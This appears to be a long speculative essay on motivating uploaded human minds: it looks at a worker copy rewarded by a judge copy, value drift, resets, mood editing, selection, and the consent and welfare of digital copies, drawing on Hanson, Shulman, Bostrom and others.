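The judge gets no reward from the program, but it is a learning mind that reads contracts all day, and its idea of good work will move toward whatever it sees. Suppose it starts out treating 90 marks out of 100 as normal and passes anything within 5 marks of normal. The worker does just enough to pass and hands in a contract worth 85. If the judge's idea of normal moves a tenth of the way toward each contract, it falls to 89.5, and next time 84.5 will pass. If the worker keeps doing just enough, normal falls to 80 after 20 contracts. Neither copy has cheated, and each contract was only 5 marks below what the judge considered normal at the time.

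When the judge's standard changes, the worker's values change with it, because she learns to want whatever the judge now rewards. To detect a change in the standard, the judge could re-mark a few contracts from the first week, with the dates removed, and compare the new marks with the old ones.

A judge restarted from a snapshot would keep its original standard, but that standard could become outdated. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online essay about making AI safe by emulating a particular person, points out that an emulation would tend to drift away from its original and would have to keep studying her to understand her goals. If the lawyer's worker has decided for good reasons to turn her comic novel into a tragedy, a judge from last year's snapshot may reject the new chapters for not being funny. The judge needs to learn what has changed and why from a source other than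 the worker.

### When drift is bad

Minds change what they want all the time, and an upload that never did would be in a poor state. It helps to distinguish value drift in general from endorsed change, which the mind approves of both before and after it happens.

In the 2025 comments on that essay, participants briefly disputed whether the second half of this test means anything. One expected a fast copy of himself to diverge from him quickly, since he already differed from who he had been ten years earlier. The essay's author replied that people usually endorse the way their values change. Another participant was sceptical and roughly estimated that 70 per cent of the apparent endorsement is a tautology, because people judge by their current values. The same participant attributed a further 20 per cent to self-justification in retrospect and only 10 per cent to real consistency, in which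 the earlier self would have approved of the change if asked.

The author answered that "past me endorses current me". The sceptic objected that a child of four or five would want the adult to spend far more on sweets and toys. The author said that he had wanted to play with swords at that age and still did, and that values settle down in adulthood and children may not be complete agents. The sceptic replied that adults' preferences also change over decades, and that people are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years. The sceptic could easily imagine being horrified by who they might become after centuries of drift.

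The percentages are guesses, but the sceptic has the stronger argument about the worker. After 30 rewarded sessions, she will probably approve of preferring contracts to friends. She might well approve of copying out telephone directories instead if the judge had rewarded her for that. Because her approval is partly a product of the reward, it is weak evidence that contracts deserve the place they now have in her life.

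Asking the lawyer before the fork gives better evidence of which changes she endorses than asking her worker afterward. She would probably agree to find contracts less unpleasant but refuse to care less about her friends, and the arrangement may cause both changes. Even if her worker is later glad of both, only the first is an endorsed change.

The earlier self can also be wrong. The worker may find that contract law is more interesting than she had realised, or that two of her friends never liked her much. The lawyer before the fork would object to the new preferences because she doesn't know what the worker knows. A change she objects to therefore needs an explanation, and the main question is whether the worker would have reached the same view if she had learned the same facts without the reward.

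### Keeping drift within limits

Nobody has tried to control value drift in an upload, so the safeguards that follow are inferences from the learning rule and the experiments.

The simplest safeguard is to limit the reward. Under the standard rule, the value of work settles at the size of the reward. If each session brings a reward of 5, work can never overtake seeing friends, valued at 6, but it can overtake reading the encyclopedia, which might be worth 4, after 11 sessions. The lawyer would therefore set the reward above the value of the distractions she wants to give up and below the value of the things she wants to keep. If her reward circuits behave as in Redish's model, though, a small reward will only delay the problem, because each session adds a little more to the value of work. She would then have to limit the total reward as well as the size of each one, for example by allowing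 only 100 rewarded sessions.

Gradual withdrawal makes the end of the arrangement easier. Suppose work has reached a value of 10 for the lawyer. If the reward drops at once from 10 to 2, the first session falls 8 short of what she expects. If it drops by 0.2 a session over 40 sessions, no session falls short by more than 2. But gradual withdrawal also prolongs the drift in her values, because she values work above friends for 28 sessions instead of six. The slow method makes sense if she hopes that skill or interest will replace the reward as it fades. A sudden stop is better if she mainly wants her old priorities back and can bear a bad week.

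She could not learn from either measure how far her values had moved. To find out, she could start a third copy from the same snapshot as the worker and let it live and work without the reward signal. This reference copy would also change as it grew older, met people and learned about contracts. If the worker wants something that the reference copy does not, the reward is therefore more likely to be the cause.

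The comparison should rest mainly on choices, since both copies know which answers would sound healthy. Each copy could be given the same ten free evenings over three months and choose between seeing friends and doing extra paid work. If the reference copy chooses friends seven times and the worker does so only twice, the reward is a likely cause. The difference could also be due to chance, because copies diverge for small reasons, such as an argument with a friend in the first week. Using three reference copies would help show how much copies differ without any reward. If all three choose friends between six and eight times, the worker's result looks like a change in values.

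The reference copy would probably procrastinate, so it would check fewer contracts than the worker and have less chance to become interested in them. Some of the difference between the two would then come from the worker's greater experience. A reference copy strictly blocked from using the encyclopedia might check more contracts and so make a fairer comparison.

A reference copy that has done the job without the reward could also help decide whether a change is endorsed. The lawyer's original snapshot knows nothing of the past three months, and the worker's opinion is partly a product of her reward. The reference copy could listen to the worker's reasons for seeing less of her friends and say whether they would persuade anyone who wasn't getting a reward of 10 per session.

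## Other ways to keep an upload willing to work

The lawyer could avoid many of these difficulties if her copies would check contracts without a reward signal. Writers on uploads have suggested resetting tired copies, editing out boredom and fatigue, raising mood permanently, inducing an obsession with the work, and choosing minds that already like work. These methods differ from the supervising copy, and from each other, in how much effort they restore, how easily they lead to wireheading, how far they change the mind's values, and how much they harm the copies.

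### Resets

Shulman starts from the fact that people's productivity varies greatly with fatigue, distraction and boredom, and falls to nothing while they sleep. His scheme would use an upload only at its best:

1. A computer saves the upload's state regularly, and the owner picks out the snapshot in which it was most productive.
2. When a short task comes up, the computer starts a copy from that snapshot.
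3. The copy does the task before its peak has passed.
4. The computer deletes the copy and gives its hardware to a fresh one for the next task.
5. If a task needs more preparation than the peak allows, one copy learns what is necessary, and the computer takes a new snapshot of it. Copies from that snapshot then do the task in short pieces.

Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Slate Star Codex's review of Hanson's *The Age of Em* gives the example of a surgeon whose operations are unrelated. The surgeon gets one good night's sleep, and every copy starts work just after it. Holidays can work the same way. One upload takes every day off, while each day a thousand copies of it work before being deleted, so every copy remembers only leisure.

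A procrastinator may not be most productive when she is most rested. The lawyer is well rested at nine in the morning and still does not start work. At five past four she is checking contracts, so copies made then would already be past the point where she usually gets stuck. But if the evening deadline got her started, a copy that learns it has all day may go back to the encyclopedia.

Resets also stop values from drifting, because every copy starts with the same values and none lasts long enough to change much. In the earlier example, one rewarded session raised the value of work from 2 to 2.8, but the next copy would start at 2 again. Resets could therefore make the judge's reward safer too. A copy could still work for a reward at the end of its hour, but the effects of the reward would never build up into an addiction, though this also means they would never build up into a habit of working.

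Resetting a copy removes what it learned along with any change in its values. Hanson estimates that copies lasting a working day or less cut costs by a factor of two or three, but lose the chance to learn from their tasks. Taking new snapshots only partly solves this, since a snapshot that keeps new knowledge also keeps any change in values that came with it. If an uploaded novelist took a new snapshot after every chapter to remember the plot, her values might drift about as far by the end of the book as if she had never been reset.

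### The time lost to briefing

Written notes can pass on some knowledge, but each fresh copy has to read them. Slate Star Codex quotes Hanson's figures for fatigue: mental performance falls by about 0.1 per cent a minute during work and recovers by about 1 per cent a minute during rest. Suppose each copy of the lawyer needs ten minutes to read which contracts remain and what each client wants. If a copy runs for *L* minutes, and its performance falls steadily from the start, it does the equivalent of this many minutes' work at full performance:

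(L − 10) − 0.0005(L² − 10²)

The first term is the time left after the briefing, and the second is the loss to fatigue. Eight hours of computing, or 480 minutes, then divide as follows:

| Length of each run | Minutes lost to briefing | Minutes lost to fatigue | Useful minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 14 | 386 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 29 | 411 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 58 | 403 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 115 | 355 |

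Two-hour runs do best, but in this example resets are still slightly worse than ordinary breaks. A single upload who rests for six minutes after each hour, and needs no briefing because she remembers her clients, would get about 423 useful minutes from the same eight hours.

Short-lived copies don't need to sleep or take evenings off. An upload who works twelve hours in every twenty-four gets about 635 useful minutes a day. A chain of two-hour copies working round the clock gets about 1,234, nearly twice as many, which is close to the lower end of Hanson's estimate. The gain would be larger for someone who idles through much of her working day. It would disappear for a novelist who needed three hours to reread her draft before writing, because a two-hour copy would run out of time before she could start.

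### Consent and Hanson's objections

Shulman expects resets to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The owner starts every copy from one snapshot with tested loyalties and replaces each copy before its loyalties can change. The scheme depends on the copies consenting to deletion, since a copy that cared about its own survival would rather escape.

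Shulman gives several reasons why some people would agree to be deleted. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it many times if other copies could take up her projects. Some people also share the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological connection, not being the same individual. To them, deletion might seem no worse than forgetting a night out. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third believed or leaned toward believing that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. As Shulman admits, that question is about a person's only successor, whereas a deleted worker leaves behind copies who did not experience her last hour.

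Consenting also means making a promise about the future, and the lawyer is bad at keeping such promises. A copy that agreed to be deleted after two hours might change its mind with ten minutes left. Whether deletion would harm the copy is a separate question.

Hanson criticised the scheme in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that relying on brief copies of one central mind would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to merge, and the single mind that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. He also argued that because evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, making them even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

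Shulman's paper partly answers the point about specialists. The extra snapshots he describes would let an owner keep one version trained for contracts and another for wills. But nobody could combine the two, and the owner would have to test the loyalties of each.

Much of Hanson's criticism concerns Shulman's larger claim that superorganisms could come to dominate whole economies. Hanson argues that values are much harder to share across a nation than within a team, and that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. These objections hardly affect one lawyer with a few copies. Hanson granted that copies of the same highly trained worker would find it easier to agree on values and so coordinate a little better.

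His alternative was to use ordinary contracts and property rights. Before a copy exists, the original agrees that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. This requires far less devotion than a superorganism does, and it needs no judge because the clients decide what the work is worth. But the penalty for idling might be weeks away. At nine, the lawyer barely responds to a benefit that will arrive at ten, so she would probably need a much shorter contract.

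### Editing out fatigue and boredom

An engineer could also try to remove the states that stop an upload from working. Shulman expects most experiments of this kind to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so each useful edit would require many failures. He also warns that fierce competition could force uploads to adopt edits that raise output but risk insanity or changed values.

A Slate Star Codex reviewer expects employers to want something like a very precise stimulant. It could target only the parts of the brain that control concentration, and an employer could switch it off at will or restore the worker from a backup if it did damage. The reviewer worries that such workers could not let their minds wander during working hours.

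Hanson claimed that uploads should feel hunger, pain, desire and deep frustration because these feelings are useful. Commenting on this claim under another Overcoming Bias post, one reader hoped that designers could replace most of the punishments with rewards. Another thought that engineers would edit motives almost at once, since they could undo any change immediately and compare the result with an unedited copy. This reader would want to edit himself to love his work and find deep meaning in it.

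Fatigue is useful because it lets people notice that they are getting worse at what they are doing. If Hanson's figure held all day, the lawyer would perform at about half her best after eight hours without a break. If an edit removed the feeling of tiredness but not the decline, she would miss clauses without sensing that she needed rest. Removing the decline itself would be better, but engineers would first have to find its cause, and they might interfere with something else that rest does, such as helping to stabilize new memories.

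Boredom presumably signals that a mind is gaining little from what it is doing. It may prompt a lawyer to look for a faster way to check standard clauses. Without it, she might read the same clause contentedly for years. Boredom may also be what eventually makes her stop reading the encyclopedia, so if an edit removed it entirely, she might find the contracts bearable but never get to them. A useful edit would have to make only the contracts less boring, which is much harder than turning down one signal.

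### A higher baseline mood

The philosopher David Pearce has long argued for using technology to replace suffering with what he calls gradients of bliss, a raised baseline mood in which some things still feel better than others. An upload with this change would need no judge to decide when to reward her, because her mood would be higher whatever she did.

*Wireheading Done Right*, an essay in defence of permanent happiness, proposes a more elaborate version. It distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast (the eagerness that stimulants produce), slow (the relaxation of a massage or an opioid) and spiritual (a change in how someone sees life as a whole). Current drugs fail partly because the brain compensates for them, so each dose has less effect than the last and stopping brings on the opposite feeling.

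The essay's remedy is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily weakens itself and makes the next kind easier to reach. Someone might be eager in the morning, creative in the afternoon and deeply relaxed at night. She could not become eager again until she had rested, so she would not get stuck in any single pleasure. No one has built such a system, and according to the essay, it would take billions of dollars of research.

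Raising the baseline mood may do little for effort. At nine, finished work is worth 3 to the lawyer and the unpleasantness of doing it is 4, so she values working at −1 and doing nothing at 0. If a better mood adds 2 to both, working is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 2, so she still does nothing. The change helps only if it also makes work less unpleasant. She would start if the unpleasantness fell below 3.

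The same mood-raising edit might make one upload more inclined to work and another less. *Wireheading Done Right* cites a 2007 study by Peter Kuppens, who found that about 30 per cent of people tend to have more energy when they feel good, another 30 per cent tend to have less, and the remaining 40 per cent show no clear link. These are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if an engineer raised someone's mood directly.

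The kind of happiness also affects how well people work. According to the essay, too much slow euphoria makes people considerably less productive, while fast euphoria focuses them on the present. Fast euphoria could be especially bad for the lawyer, who procrastinates because she already gives too little weight to the next hour.

Nick Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that digital drugs or surgery would make it possible to choose an upload's mood (quoted in Qualia Computing's *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, 2017). If investors owned the uploads, they would choose whichever mood was most productive in each job, which might not be happiness. An upload who sets her own mood can choose one she likes, but if she can change the setting whenever she wants, she can also keep raising it until bad news no longer registers. To prevent this, she would need to fix the setting in advance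 or give someone else control of it, as with the reward signal.

### Induced devotion

In Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky*, a much more extreme method called Focus makes people obsessed with an assigned speciality. The rulers of one society infect people with a virus that lives in the brain, technicians adjust its effects, and other people have to look after the victims. The novel is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such a condition is possible, but it shows what perfect motivation might look like.

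Stimulant binges are a rough real-world parallel. According to *Wireheading Done Right*, people on methamphetamine often repeat one pleasant activity, such as gaming or gambling, for tens of hours. The drug reinforces whatever they are doing, as well as further use of the drug. An engineer who wanted a worker devoted to checking contracts would therefore have to make sure the worker was doing that, and not reading about contracts in the encyclopedia, when the effect took hold.

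Slate Star Codex considers uploads with stimulant-like edits whose employer controls their reward signal. Such a worker would never think, or want to think, about anything except the task. The reviewer regards this as worse than slavery. A supervising copy would have the same control over reward, so it is safer than an employer only if the rewards stay small, the worker can stop the arrangement, and the supervising copy still wants the life that the upload wanted before the fork.

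A devoted worker has little reason to wirehead, because she wants the contracts checked and would get nothing from a false feeling that they were. But making her devoted means changing her values as much as possible. The lawyer who hoped to write a novel would refuse that change beforehand, so it fails the test for endorsed change, even though she would probably approve of it afterwards. The change might also make her worse at the job, because someone who cares only about checking contracts may never tell a client that he doesn't need one.

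### Minds that already like work

Employers may not need to change anyone if they can copy people who already work hard. The fall in wages that Hanson predicted in 1994 requires only a few uploads willing to be copied. Among contract lawyers, for example, many would lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working could be copies of the one who would accept the lowest wage.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand people. He expects these copies to be unusually persistent and conscientious, to get up early, and to work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience. Employers would want trainees to differ widely in ability, so they could copy the best one, but would want the finished workers to be much alike. Hanson conceded in 1994 that large families of copies would think too much alike to do well in some creative trades, but he thought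 standard workers might have an advantage in contract law.

This would solve the employer's problem but not the lawyer's, because she wants to get more done herself and employers would hire someone else. She could, however, select among her own copies, much as Shulman suggests for education. He would teach thousands of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the starting point for the next round, and delete the rest. The lawyer might find a version of herself who had picked up good habits. But if she judged only by output, she might just as easily choose a copy who had stopped caring about friends.

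Selection can change a population's values without using the reward signal or changing any individual's values, because some minds become common and others rare. It is uncertain whether the common ones would be happy. One commenter at Overcoming Bias argued that uploads under strong selection would come to want whatever helped them multiply, and that most would not get it once resources ran short. Another replied that farmers could fill the world with pigs and still keep them all happy. The first answered that uploads, unlike pigs, would make choices that affect how many offspring they have. *Wireheading Done Right* raises the concern that the winners would be minds indifferent to how they or anyone else felt, because they would waste no resources on making life pleasant.

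### The methods compared

Some of the methods can work together. For example, a judge could reward short-lived copies for work on contracts while a longer-lived copy with a slightly better mood writes the novel. The table rates each method separately. Apart from the arithmetic for resets, the ratings are judgements about technology that does not exist.

| Method | Effort restored | Risk of wireheading | Value drift | Cost to the copies |
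|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising copy | High if the judge can recognise good work | Moderate; depends on the lock and the judge's honesty | High unless the rewards are limited | The worker depends on the judge, who reads all day without reward |
| Resets | High for short tasks, low for long projects | Low | Very low, but rises with each new snapshot | Lost memories and many deletions |
| Editing out fatigue and boredom | Uncertain; could also prolong idling | Low if she cannot make further edits | Moderate | Failed experiments and unnoticed mistakes |
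| Raised baseline mood | Probably small; varies from person to person | Low if the setting is out of her reach | Low | Small if bad news still registers |
| Induced devotion | Very high for the assigned task | Low | Extreme | Loss of nearly everything else she cared about |
| Selection | High, but mostly from other minds | Low | Low in each mind, high in the population | Lost work for the minds that nobody copies |

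## Consent, welfare and the standing of each copy

The lawyer agrees to the arrangement before the fork, but only one of her two copies will have to work for a reward that the other controls.

### Whose promise it was

Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and told them to ignore any order to release him. Some psychiatric patients do something similar with an advance directive. A woman who has had several episodes of mania may sign a document, while she is well, asking her doctors to treat her next time even if she refuses. The lawyer can defend her plan in the same way:

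1. A person may limit her own later choices to protect something she cares about.
2. At midnight, the lawyer knows what will tempt her at nine and what she would rather do.
3. The worker is the lawyer at a later time.
4. The judge's control over the worker is therefore a limit that the lawyer has placed on herself.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give this argument some support. They say the benefits of editable minds include protecting ideals from momentary temptation and keeping promises. They also suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, much as people today are responsible for what they did years ago.

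The third premise is the weak point, because the judge is also the lawyer at a later time, and the judge and the worker are two people. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) discusses a man called Dave whose brain survives the scan, leaving both a BioDave and a DigiDave. BioDave seems to be the original, with the better claim to Dave's possessions and friends. When an upload forks, neither copy has the original brain, so neither has that advantage. A closer comparison is a case Chalmers takes from Derek Parfit, in which the two halves of a brain go on working in separate bodies. On Parfit's view, what matters in survival carries over to both resulting people.

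If Parfit is right, the promise is largely the worker's own, because she remembers making it and still has the reasons she had then. The judge is neither her earlier self nor her later one, but Ulysses also relied on other people, his sailors, so involving a second person does not defeat the argument. The bigger difference is who benefits. Ulysses endured the ropes and heard the song himself, whereas after the fork the worker may do all the checking while the judge ends the month with the money and the time to write a novel.

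Suppose a lawyer is asked to spend a month as two copies, a worker and a judge, and the month is worth −2 to the worker and 8 to the judge. The lawyer, who in some sense expects to become both, might accept because the average is 3. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that you cannot make up for stealing from one person by giving generously to another. The copies are closer to each other than strangers are, but the worker still gets the −2 and none of the judge's 8. They could reduce this inequality by sharing their earnings or taking turns at each job.

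Asking the worker whether she still agrees, just after the fork and before the first reward, would meet much of the objection. She has the lawyer's values, and she now knows which copy she is. If she says yes, both people have consented, but if she says no, the arrangement ends and the lawyer has created a person who needs hardware and doesn't want to check contracts.

Even consent given at that point can't cover everything, because the worker doesn't yet know what the reward is like. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may change their motives without foreseeing some drawback, and then not want to change back. Ulysses needed the ropes only until his ship had passed the Sirens. Similarly, the worker's promise may be enough to keep her working through a bad morning, or even a bad week, but not through a year in which she asks every day to leave.

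### Consent after the rewards begin

After thirty rewarded sessions, the worker may say she is glad to continue. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if a digital mind can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. They add that consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it.

Bradley and Saad explore the problem through the story of Emma, an emulation based on brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company that makes her monitors her thoughts, deceives her about where she is, erases her memories and makes unwanted thoughts distressing until she sincerely holds the values it wants. It could probably get her to agree to all this, but they see four problems with relying on her agreement:

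- The company has to start shaping her before she can agree to it.
- Her consent would not be informed, because the company has to keep deceiving her.
- The treatment is mainly for other people's benefit, which calls for stronger evidence of consent, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger.
- Her mind keeps changing, so consent at one stage doesn't show that she would consent at the next.

The lawyer avoids the first problem by agreeing before the fork. She can avoid most of the second by telling the worker about the planted mistakes and letting her read the log of rewards. The third is less serious if the worker gets a fair share of the earnings. The fourth remains because the rewards still change what the worker wants.

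Addiction raises a similar difficulty. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity*, which discusses the ethics of treating severe obesity with electrodes, says that autonomous patients must be able to understand, appreciate, evaluate and control their actions, and that severely obese patients generally meet the first three conditions. So does the lawyer who knows at nine in the morning that she should start work and doesn't. If the reward gets her started, it gives her some of the control she lacked, which is the best reason to think it makes her more autonomous.

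An addict often loses control, as the woman with the thalamic electrode did. The worker might keep control but lose the ability to evaluate the arrangement independently. She could start promptly at nine and plan her day well, yet judge everything by values that the reward has altered. This would be hard to notice because she would seem more self-disciplined than before.

The worker's consent still has some weight. Doctors accept consent to methadone treatment from patients with opioid addiction, even though they may crave opioids. But her refusal is better evidence of whether the arrangement is good for her than her agreement is. Suppose that workers for whom it is good agree to renew it 95 per cent of the time, and workers for whom it is bad agree 80 per cent of the time because they want the next reward. If the two cases start out equally likely, agreement raises the chance that the arrangement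 is good from 50 to only about 54 per cent, while refusal raises the chance that it is bad from 50 to 80 per cent.

### Willing servants

Some philosophers would say that the worker's wishes deserve respect wherever they came from. Bradley and Saad describe Steve Petersen's thought experiment about a "Person-o-matic", a machine that makes artificial people to any specification. Petersen argues that it is permissible to make people who want above all to serve us. Their work would give them what they most want, and a defender can add that nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that shape their desires.

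Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza discuss Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument whose makers give it a deep desire to plunge into the sun. It knows they designed it this way, approves, and will feel intense pleasure as it dissolves and sends back its last findings. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission were trivial enough, Sun Probe would lack self-respect, and creating it would be wrong. Another objection is that willing servants may have no opportunity to reflect on and change their values.

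Checking contracts is useful and doesn't require anyone's death, so the worry about self-respect is weaker here. It becomes serious if the worker comes to see herself only as a checker of contracts, like the Focused specialists in Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky*. The objection about reflection applies even in much less extreme cases, since a worker who spends every free hour on contracts may never ask whether she should be doing so.

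Bradley and Saad point out that Petersen's servants want to serve from the start, whereas Emma's makers have to change her values through training. The worker, like Emma, starts with other plans. Even if it is acceptable to employ the contented person she becomes, turning her into that person may have been wrong.

In their earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why engineering a digital mind's preferences might be less objectionable than engineering a child's. Its makers may have no default preferences to leave in place, and they might be able to design a mind with no deeper inclinations that conflict with the engineered ones. Neither reason applies to an upload. She already had preferences that could be left in place, and she may still have a deeper wish to write that conflicts with her new enthusiasm for contracts.

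The lawyer's arrangement is easier to justify than a willing servant's in one respect, because she chose it herself. People take up careers and have children knowing that this will change what they care about. But her choice helps to justify only the changes she endorsed beforehand, and she did not endorse losing her friends.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which Emma's makers may wrong her, and the lawyer's arrangement includes milder versions of several. The worker can't move to another machine (confinement). The judge may read her mental state (surveillance), plants mistakes in her contracts (deception) and uses rewards that reshape her wishes (brainwashing). Bradley and Saad argue that the methods for making a mind reliably want what its makers want are often ways of mistreating it, though they don't claim that shaping a mind's motives ethically is impossible. Closer monitoring, stronger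 locks and hidden tests likewise help the judge catch idling but give the worker less privacy and freedom.

### Whether the worker is well off

Suppose the rewards have continued for two years. The worker is delighted by contracts, has dropped her friends and wants nothing else.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. By that standard the working copy is very well off, provided that she enjoys the work and doesn't merely feel driven to do it. Shulman and Bostrom note that boredom and tolerance limit how much pleasure people get from repetition, and that digital minds could be free of those limits. A faithful upload would still have them, so she might come to enjoy the work less while still producing as much.

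According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. The worker wants contracts and has plenty of them. But simple versions of the theory make it very easy to be well off. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist. Some philosophers therefore exclude unreasonable desires, such as an obsessive desire to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others require that the person endorse the desire or have suitable feelings about it. The worker's desire for contracts probably passes all these tests, because her work is useful, she is glad to want it, and she enjoys it.

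The result might change if the lawyer's earlier desires still counted. She may have wanted for twenty years to write a novel before the worker lost interest. However, an adult who wanted to drive trains as a child is not obviously worse off for working in an office. There is more reason to count the old desire if the worker lost it because of the reward than if the worker outgrew it.

Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for a person whatever her attitude to them. Shulman and Bostrom give knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue and aesthetic appreciation as common examples. They also describe an account on which the best achievements consist of meeting challenging goals through plans with many levels of smaller plans. By that measure, checking routine contracts is some achievement, but less than writing a good novel. The worker has also lost her friends, so she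 may well be worse off than the lawyer was, despite being happier.

As a replacement for those friends, the judge could offer the worker loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, which Shulman and Bostrom suggest might be what friendship consists of. But the judge also decides several times a day whether she gets her reward, so neither she nor the judge could easily tell her affection for it from her desire for the next reward.

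These theories differ on how well life goes for a worker who wants only contracts, but under all of them it goes well for one who enjoys contracts and still sees her friends. The lawyer can't be sure which theory is right, so it makes sense for her to accept somewhat lower output to let the worker keep her friendships.

How much this matters depends partly on whether uploads are conscious. Bradley and Saad consider it reasonable to assign at least a 50 per cent chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They argue that even a 1 per cent chance would require her makers to justify what they do to her.

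### Withheld reward and withdrawal

Honest workers will sometimes lose rewards they have earned. If the better judge approves good work 90 per cent of the time, a worker who completes eight good sessions a day will be wrongly refused a reward about 24 times a month.

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest improving the welfare of an AI system by giving it high rewards that are also better than it expects. Once the worker has learned that good work earns 10 nine times out of ten, she expects 9. Approval is then a positive surprise of 1, while refusal is a negative surprise of 9. On average they cancel out:

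(0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 9) = 0

If happiness depended entirely on surprise, a large hourly reward would make a worker happier only until she learned to expect it. Happiness probably doesn't depend entirely on surprise, because people also enjoy meals they expected. But the worker may still be less happy than the size of the reward suggests.

Nobody knows how withdrawal would feel to an upload, though the protests of the patient B-19 and the opioid patient's returning cravings suggest that it could be unpleasant. The judge might argue that the worker's earlier pleasure makes up for any such suffering. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's reply to similar arguments, that you can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. By the same reasoning, the judge couldn't justify withholding a reward out of spite. The reply has less force against ordinary disappointments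 that the worker accepted in advance, or against a difficult week at the end if the judge warned her and reduced the reward gradually.

### Deleting a copy

A lawyer who takes every precaution might create sixteen people in one year, besides the worker: twelve judges (one for each month), three reference copies and a copy to hear appeals. She probably can't afford to run them all indefinitely.

Bradley and Saad take the common-sense view that destroying a person usually wrongs her seriously. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. The time since the fork seems to matter, because a copy deleted after an hour has little that the others lack, but after two years the worker has memories and relationships that no other copy has. Shulman and Bostrom also say that dying young may be a greater deprivation for someone who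 could have lived a very long time.

A hedonist who cares only about total happiness might see no loss in deleting the worker if an equally happy copy took over her hardware. A desire theorist would ask whether she wants to continue. She may not mind being deleted, since another copy can check the contracts. But her indifference is weak evidence that deletion is harmless if the reward has destroyed her interest in everything else.

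Bostrom and Shulman recommend preserving the final state of the most advanced AI systems so that someone could revive them later. They suggest that it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the budget on storage. For the lawyer, that would be about a hundredth of the cost of a judge who reads for six minutes an hour. But a snapshot doesn't help the worker if nobody restarts it. Bradley and Saad ask how a company would decide when to back Emma up, and what would stop it from eventually destroying the backups. It would be better to make fewer copies and to set aside money for each one before starting it.

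### Who sets the level

Doctors have already had to decide how happy a brain stimulator should make a patient. *How happy is too happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, when he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10.

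| Volts | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | About normal | About normal |
| 4 | 10 | None |
| 5 | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day the man asked for a higher setting, because he wanted to be a "little happier" over the following weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that constant elation might be unhealthy and that people should leave room for natural changes in mood. The man accepted this, but after a while he stopped coming to his check-ups.

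Synofzik and colleagues argued that doctors need not exceed an established therapeutic level at a patient's request, and that patients don't decide how to set their pacemakers. Nautilus objects that few people understand heart rhythms, but everyone is an expert on their own mood. Synofzik needed the patient's reports to know that 5 volts made the patient anxious, but neither of them could learn from a short test at 4 volts what a month at that level would be like.

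According to Nautilus, the paper does not treat raising happiness in this way as necessarily unethical. The problem is the lack of evidence that it benefits the patient, especially since the device costs about $20,000 and the operation and hospital care another $50,000 to $100,000. Raising an upload's reward would cost almost nothing, so of these two objections only the lack of evidence would apply.

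Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* discusses another patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who was very happy with her stimulation although it had not reduced her symptoms. The judge might similarly find that the worker loved her rewards but checked no more contracts than before. The judge would then want to end an arrangement that the worker wanted to keep.

The judge is less suited than a doctor to decide how happy the worker should be, because it wants her to finish the contracts. It should control only the reward for particular pieces of work. The worker could set her own baseline mood within a safe range, but any change would take several days to take effect.

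### Protections for the worker

The protections she needs depend partly on which of these arguments is right.

| View | Protections that follow |
|---|---|
| The agreement is a promise to herself | An end date set before the fork, and the right to leave after a few days' notice |
| The worker is a separate person | A chance to refuse before the first reward, the right to leave at any time, and an outside arbiter |
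| Reward can produce consent | Renewal only after several days without reward, and a veto for an earlier snapshot |
| Hedonism | A minimum level of well-being, and gradual withdrawal |
| Desire theories | Regular chances to reconsider what she wants, with other work still open to her |
| Objective-list theories | Time for friends and her own projects that the judge can't take away |

The right to leave is of little use to a worker who has nowhere to go. Bradley and Saad argue that paying Emma the market rate would not make her pay fair, because she would lack ready access to the money and adequate chances to find other work. The worker should therefore have her own account, with enough money to keep her running for several months, and the right to move to other hardware once she leaves.

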